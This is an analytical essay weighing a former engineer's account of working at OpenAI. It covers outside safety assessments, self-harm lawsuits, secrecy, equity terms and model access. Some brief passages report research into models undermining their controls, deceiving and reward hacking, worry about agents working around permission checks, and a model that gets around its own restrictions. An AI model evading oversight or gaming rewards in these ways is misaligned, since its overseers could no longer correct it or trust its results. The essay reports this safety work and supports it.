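- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would give it away.
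- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes.
- In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.
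- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

The scheme gives outsiders less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could also ask to speak to staff OpenAI had not approved in advance.

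The people assessing OpenAI's safety cannot see Slack conversations that an ordinary product engineer could follow. This is a serious limitation because, by French-Owen's account, everything at the company ran on Slack. The assessors do get training data, unreleased models and monitoring records, which French-Owen may never have used and which are probably better evidence of how a model behaves. They would learn more from Slack about how staff reacted to a bad result.

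OpenAI also restricts what outside assessors can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors made them public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers when such restrictions have weakened its conclusions. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and the work they would do, but he did not think the arrangement met Altman's promise.

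By late 2026, French-Owen's description of OpenAI's focus no longer fit the company's most visible safety work. It may still be true of how most safety staff spend their time, because a company with so many users will always need a large staff to deal with abuse. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this.

### The practical risks he named

OpenAI's focus on practical risks did not guarantee that it had them under control. In August 2025, six weeks after the essay appeared, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable during long conversations. It later denied responsibility in court.

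That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people, which explains why so many employees would work on self-harm risks and why even a low rate of failure would affect a lot of people. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT caused these users' distress or answered them badly.

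French-Owen has not written about self-harm since, but he has returned to prompt injection. In February 2026, he thought the best protection available was to run an agent in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, though he found this too difficult to set up. Even in a sandbox, an agent with private data and open internet access would remain vulnerable. He was also reluctant to switch off Codex's permission checks, partly because the models were "so determined" and he worried about how they might behave even without an attacker.

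## Secrecy, public scrutiny and whether the essay can be trusted

The attention OpenAI attracted shocked French-Owen. When he told people where he worked, they already had an opinion of the company. He regularly read OpenAI news in the press before the company had told its staff, and a number of Twitter users ran bots that looked for signs of new features.

French-Owen attributes the company's secrecy to public scrutiny. Under this secrecy, he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and the company kept separate Slack workspaces and tightly controlled its revenue and spending figures.

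French-Owen's explanation that OpenAI is secretive because of public scrutiny is plausible but incomplete. Stories that reach reporters before employees probably come from someone inside, and restricting access limits how much any one person can leak. But OpenAI would have wanted to hide its plans from competitors even if no journalist had cared about them. French-Owen says that staff watched Meta, Google and Anthropic closely, and he was sure those companies were doing the same.

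The leaks have continued. In June 2026, OpenAI announced its confidential filing for a stock market listing because it expected the news to leak, according to the Associated Press' *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it* (2026). Filing confidentially let the company temporarily keep its revenue breakdown private, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing*. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. If the report is right, outsiders now have the kind of number French-Owen said the company guarded more closely.

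### Watching Twitter

OpenAI also paid attention to what people said about it on Twitter. French-Owen writes that if a post about the company went viral there, someone at OpenAI would probably read it and consider it. A friend of his joked that "this company runs on twitter vibes". French-Owen partly defends the habit, since OpenAI sells to consumers and needs to know what they think. The company also measured how many people used its products and how many kept using them, but he thought the mood on Twitter mattered just as much.

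French-Owen gives no example of a Twitter post that changed a product, so his account is better evidence that OpenAI watched Twitter than that Twitter influenced its decisions. If the mood on Twitter did count for as much as the usage figures, OpenAI was giving a lot of weight to a small and unusually vocal part of its audience.

### An exposé and a puff piece

An account named calvinfo submitted the essay to Hacker News, a forum for programmers run by Y Combinator, so French-Owen probably posted it himself. After about ten hours it had 405 points and 222 comments, according to a snapshot on frontpage, a site that copies the forum's discussions.

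Willison praised the essay for its detail and was mainly interested in the engineering. He picked out its descriptions of the software OpenAI used, how ChatGPT had shaped the rest of the code, and how small experiments become part of large training runs.

Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* makes the essay sound close to an exposé, but French-Owen devotes only four sentences to secrecy. He uses "chaotic" once, for the merger of the two Codex teams, and softens it with "slightly". The headline has some basis, since he describes plenty of disorder, including failing tests and duplicated work, but the article goes further than he does. It says OpenAI's secrecy makes Apple look like an open book, and warns that an employee who misses a Slack message might miss a product launch. French-Owen says only that Slack is very distracting for disorganised people and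 workable for those who manage their notifications.

Thubron's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession* is closer to the text, since French-Owen does stress speed and say the company paid a lot of attention to Twitter, now called X. But Thubron adds that viral trends seem to have a big influence on future products, which the essay does not establish. He also mentions other people's reports of 14-hour days and regular burnout. A hurried reader could easily attribute these to French-Owen, who describes an exhausting sprint but never mentions burnout.

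Both articles report that French-Owen thought his colleagues meant well, and Thubron's ends with him saying that joining OpenAI was one of the best moves he ever made. Someone who saw only the headlines would think he was much unhappier there.

### Reasons to doubt the praise

Many readers on Hacker News had the opposite complaint. One called the essay a puff piece, and another thought it sounded too good to be true, almost as if OpenAI had planted it to help with recruiting after Meta hired away some of its best people.

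The most careful version of this criticism came from a reader who argued that criticising a former employer in public can only damage a career, while praise can only help. French-Owen might want to start another company, and would then need investors and contacts. The reader also noted that, by French-Owen's own account, OpenAI read what people posted about it. French-Owen did go back to building his own software, so the argument has some force.

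He may also have had a financial interest in OpenAI. One commenter assumed he still owned shares, and the essay does not say whether he did. A statement either way would have helped readers judge the essay.

Another commenter accused him of leaving days after he first became entitled to his shares. Many technology companies make new employees wait a year before they own any of their equity. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, explains that employees typically receive a quarter of their equity at that point, and that OpenAI had now dropped the wait. If the usual year applied to French-Owen, he stayed for at least three weeks after it ended. One defender replied that leaving then isn't cynical, because a company that wants a longer commitment can set a longer wait. The timing doesn't affect whether his descriptions are accurate.

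French-Owen's defenders pointed out that he was already rich from the sale of Segment. A critic answered that wealthy people still want connections and interesting work. That is true, but those motives aren't financial, so the reply makes his OpenAI shares a weaker explanation for his tone.

Two people who had worked with French-Owen also vouched for his character, though neither described seeing him at OpenAI. One, a former Segment employee, said French-Owen had worked just as intensely there, had little ego and always looked for the hardest problem. The other called him one of the most authentic people he had worked with in technology.

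French-Owen complains about the code, the slow tests and the amount of safety research that OpenAI did not publish. These criticisms are real but mild. He criticises nobody at the company by name, and his sharpest technical judgement is about Microsoft's Azure.

Readers disagreed about whether such a favourable essay was unusual. One said that former employees rarely describe their old jobs so positively. Others thought that most farewell posts were positive and that few people bothered to share them. If they are right, French-Owen's friendly tone is very weak evidence about OpenAI, because he might have written much the same about any decent employer.

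French-Owen's factual descriptions deserve more trust than his praise. Thousands of people could have contradicted him about Slack, the size of the Codex team or the state of the code. At least one OpenAI employee joined the discussion and corrected other commenters about the company's equity rules, but did not dispute his account. This suggests that the essay contained no glaring errors about daily work, but doesn't prove it, because current staff may have their own reasons for staying quiet.

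### The agreements that forbade criticism

Some readers suspected that OpenAI could still punish former employees who criticised it, a reasonable concern given its past practice. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing staff to accept a non-disparagement agreement. According to Piper's report, which Willison (2024) quoted at the time, the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed would violate it.

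People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer told Vox such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he was embarrassed by the provision that allowed it and had not known about it. Vox then published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company the power to take back former employees' vested equity. Altman therefore had the chance to read the relevant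 clause, though his signature doesn't prove that he did.

Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, saying it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It would release people from existing clauses unless the promise was mutual, according to a statement quoted by Quartz.

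French-Owen joined OpenAI that same month and left more than a year after the company announced these changes. There is no evidence that he signed a non-disparagement agreement. The essay doesn't mention an exit agreement, but that omission doesn't suggest that one existed.

### Whether former staff could sell their shares

OpenAI may also have been able to put pressure on former employees through their equity. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Is OpenAI OK?* that the company could forbid people from ever selling their vested equity, and that it still had this power on 16 July 2025, the day after French-Owen published his essay. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, and shares are worth much less to someone who cannot sell them.

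Gwern raised the same point on Hacker News in reply to an OpenAI employee posting as tedsanders. The employee had said it was probably wrong to suggest that French-Owen was being positive to protect his shares, because OpenAI had never enforced its threat to cancel equity, had removed it and had admitted making a big mistake. Gwern answered that, as far as he knew, the limits on selling shares still applied. The employee said that OpenAI had fixed this too.

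Gwern then asked whether people could now sell to any buyer they liked, outside the sales the company organised. The employee said they still could not.

The two were partly talking about different things. OpenAI's rules had once allowed it to decide who could take part in its tender offers, or organised share sales. In June 2024, the company changed the rules so that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). This was an improvement, since leaving no longer put people at a disadvantage. But former employees still depended largely on OpenAI to turn their shares into cash and could not sell whenever and to whomever they wanted, which was Gwern's complaint.

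That was still broadly true in 2026. In August, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to 智通财经's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The report describes employer-organised sales as the main way for staff to sell their shares before a listing, although some also sell privately. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the listing would not come until 2027.

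French-Owen could not have sold shares in the large sale of October 2025. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), and he had joined OpenAI only seventeen months before the sale. Any shares he had when he wrote the essay would have given him a reason to want OpenAI to do well, but they are not evidence that he feared punishment.

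### Good people and bad decisions

French-Owen writes that although the press often maligned OpenAI, everyone he met there was "actually trying to do the right thing". The better objection on Hacker News was that his observation proved very little, and hardly anyone accused him of lying about it.

One reader said the same was true of almost every company that makes morally questionable decisions. In this reader's view, good people justify their work by telling themselves that a harmful product will eventually benefit society, because they will use the money and power it brings for good, and that somebody worse would build it if they didn't. Another reader argued that employees who each do the right thing can still collectively follow their leaders in the wrong direction. A third doubted that many people would say anything else about their former colleagues.

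A commenter who had worked for a casino software company disputed that good intentions are so common, saying that casinos had "fully shameless villains" in charge. If some workplaces are like that, French-Owen's remark is somewhat informative. But he could only speak for the people he met, and polite Slack messages would not show how executives made their most important decisions.

The employee who defended OpenAI on Hacker News said he was disappointed that the company's exit agreements had ever existed. There is no reason to doubt him, and many of his colleagues probably felt the same. But their good intentions did not keep the threat out of the agreements, and OpenAI withdrew it only after a journalist made it public.

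French-Owen's claim is a fair answer to people who think OpenAI's staff are cynical or malicious, but it doesn't address objections to the company's priorities, such as those Leike and Robinson raised when they resigned.

### Who gets the best models

French-Owen most appreciated that OpenAI "walks the walk" in sharing the benefits of AI. Anyone could get an answer from ChatGPT without logging in, and most models soon became available to startups through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build on them. The company did not reserve its most advanced models for large businesses with annual contracts. He thought it deserved a lot of credit for this, because the industry could easily have developed differently.

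French-Owen is right that offering wide access was generous compared with selling only to big companies. But ChatGPT does not necessarily answer with OpenAI's best model, and he doesn't distinguish the two. Wide access also suited OpenAI, which he says elsewhere measured everything in subscriptions.

On Hacker News, one developer said French-Owen should have compared OpenAI with its direct competitors. The developer said that only OpenAI required strict identity checks before developers could use its most advanced models through the API, and that it hid its models' written reasoning while Anthropic showed it. Another reader replied that Anthropic had repeatedly banned his accounts and that his appeals had no effect. The identity checks did not affect ordinary ChatGPT users, but they weaken the claim that anyone could sign up and start building.

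Altman still described broad access as a goal in June 2026, saying he wanted to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more cautious in practice that year, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and limiting even its own staff's access to the model for long tasks.

OpenAI gave safety reasons for these restrictions, so they don't show that it had begun to favour rich customers, but they limit what French-Owen could promise on its behalf. He treats quick, wide release as plainly good, and for most of the models he knew it may have been. But quickly giving everyone a model that gets around its own restrictions would be a reason to criticise OpenAI.
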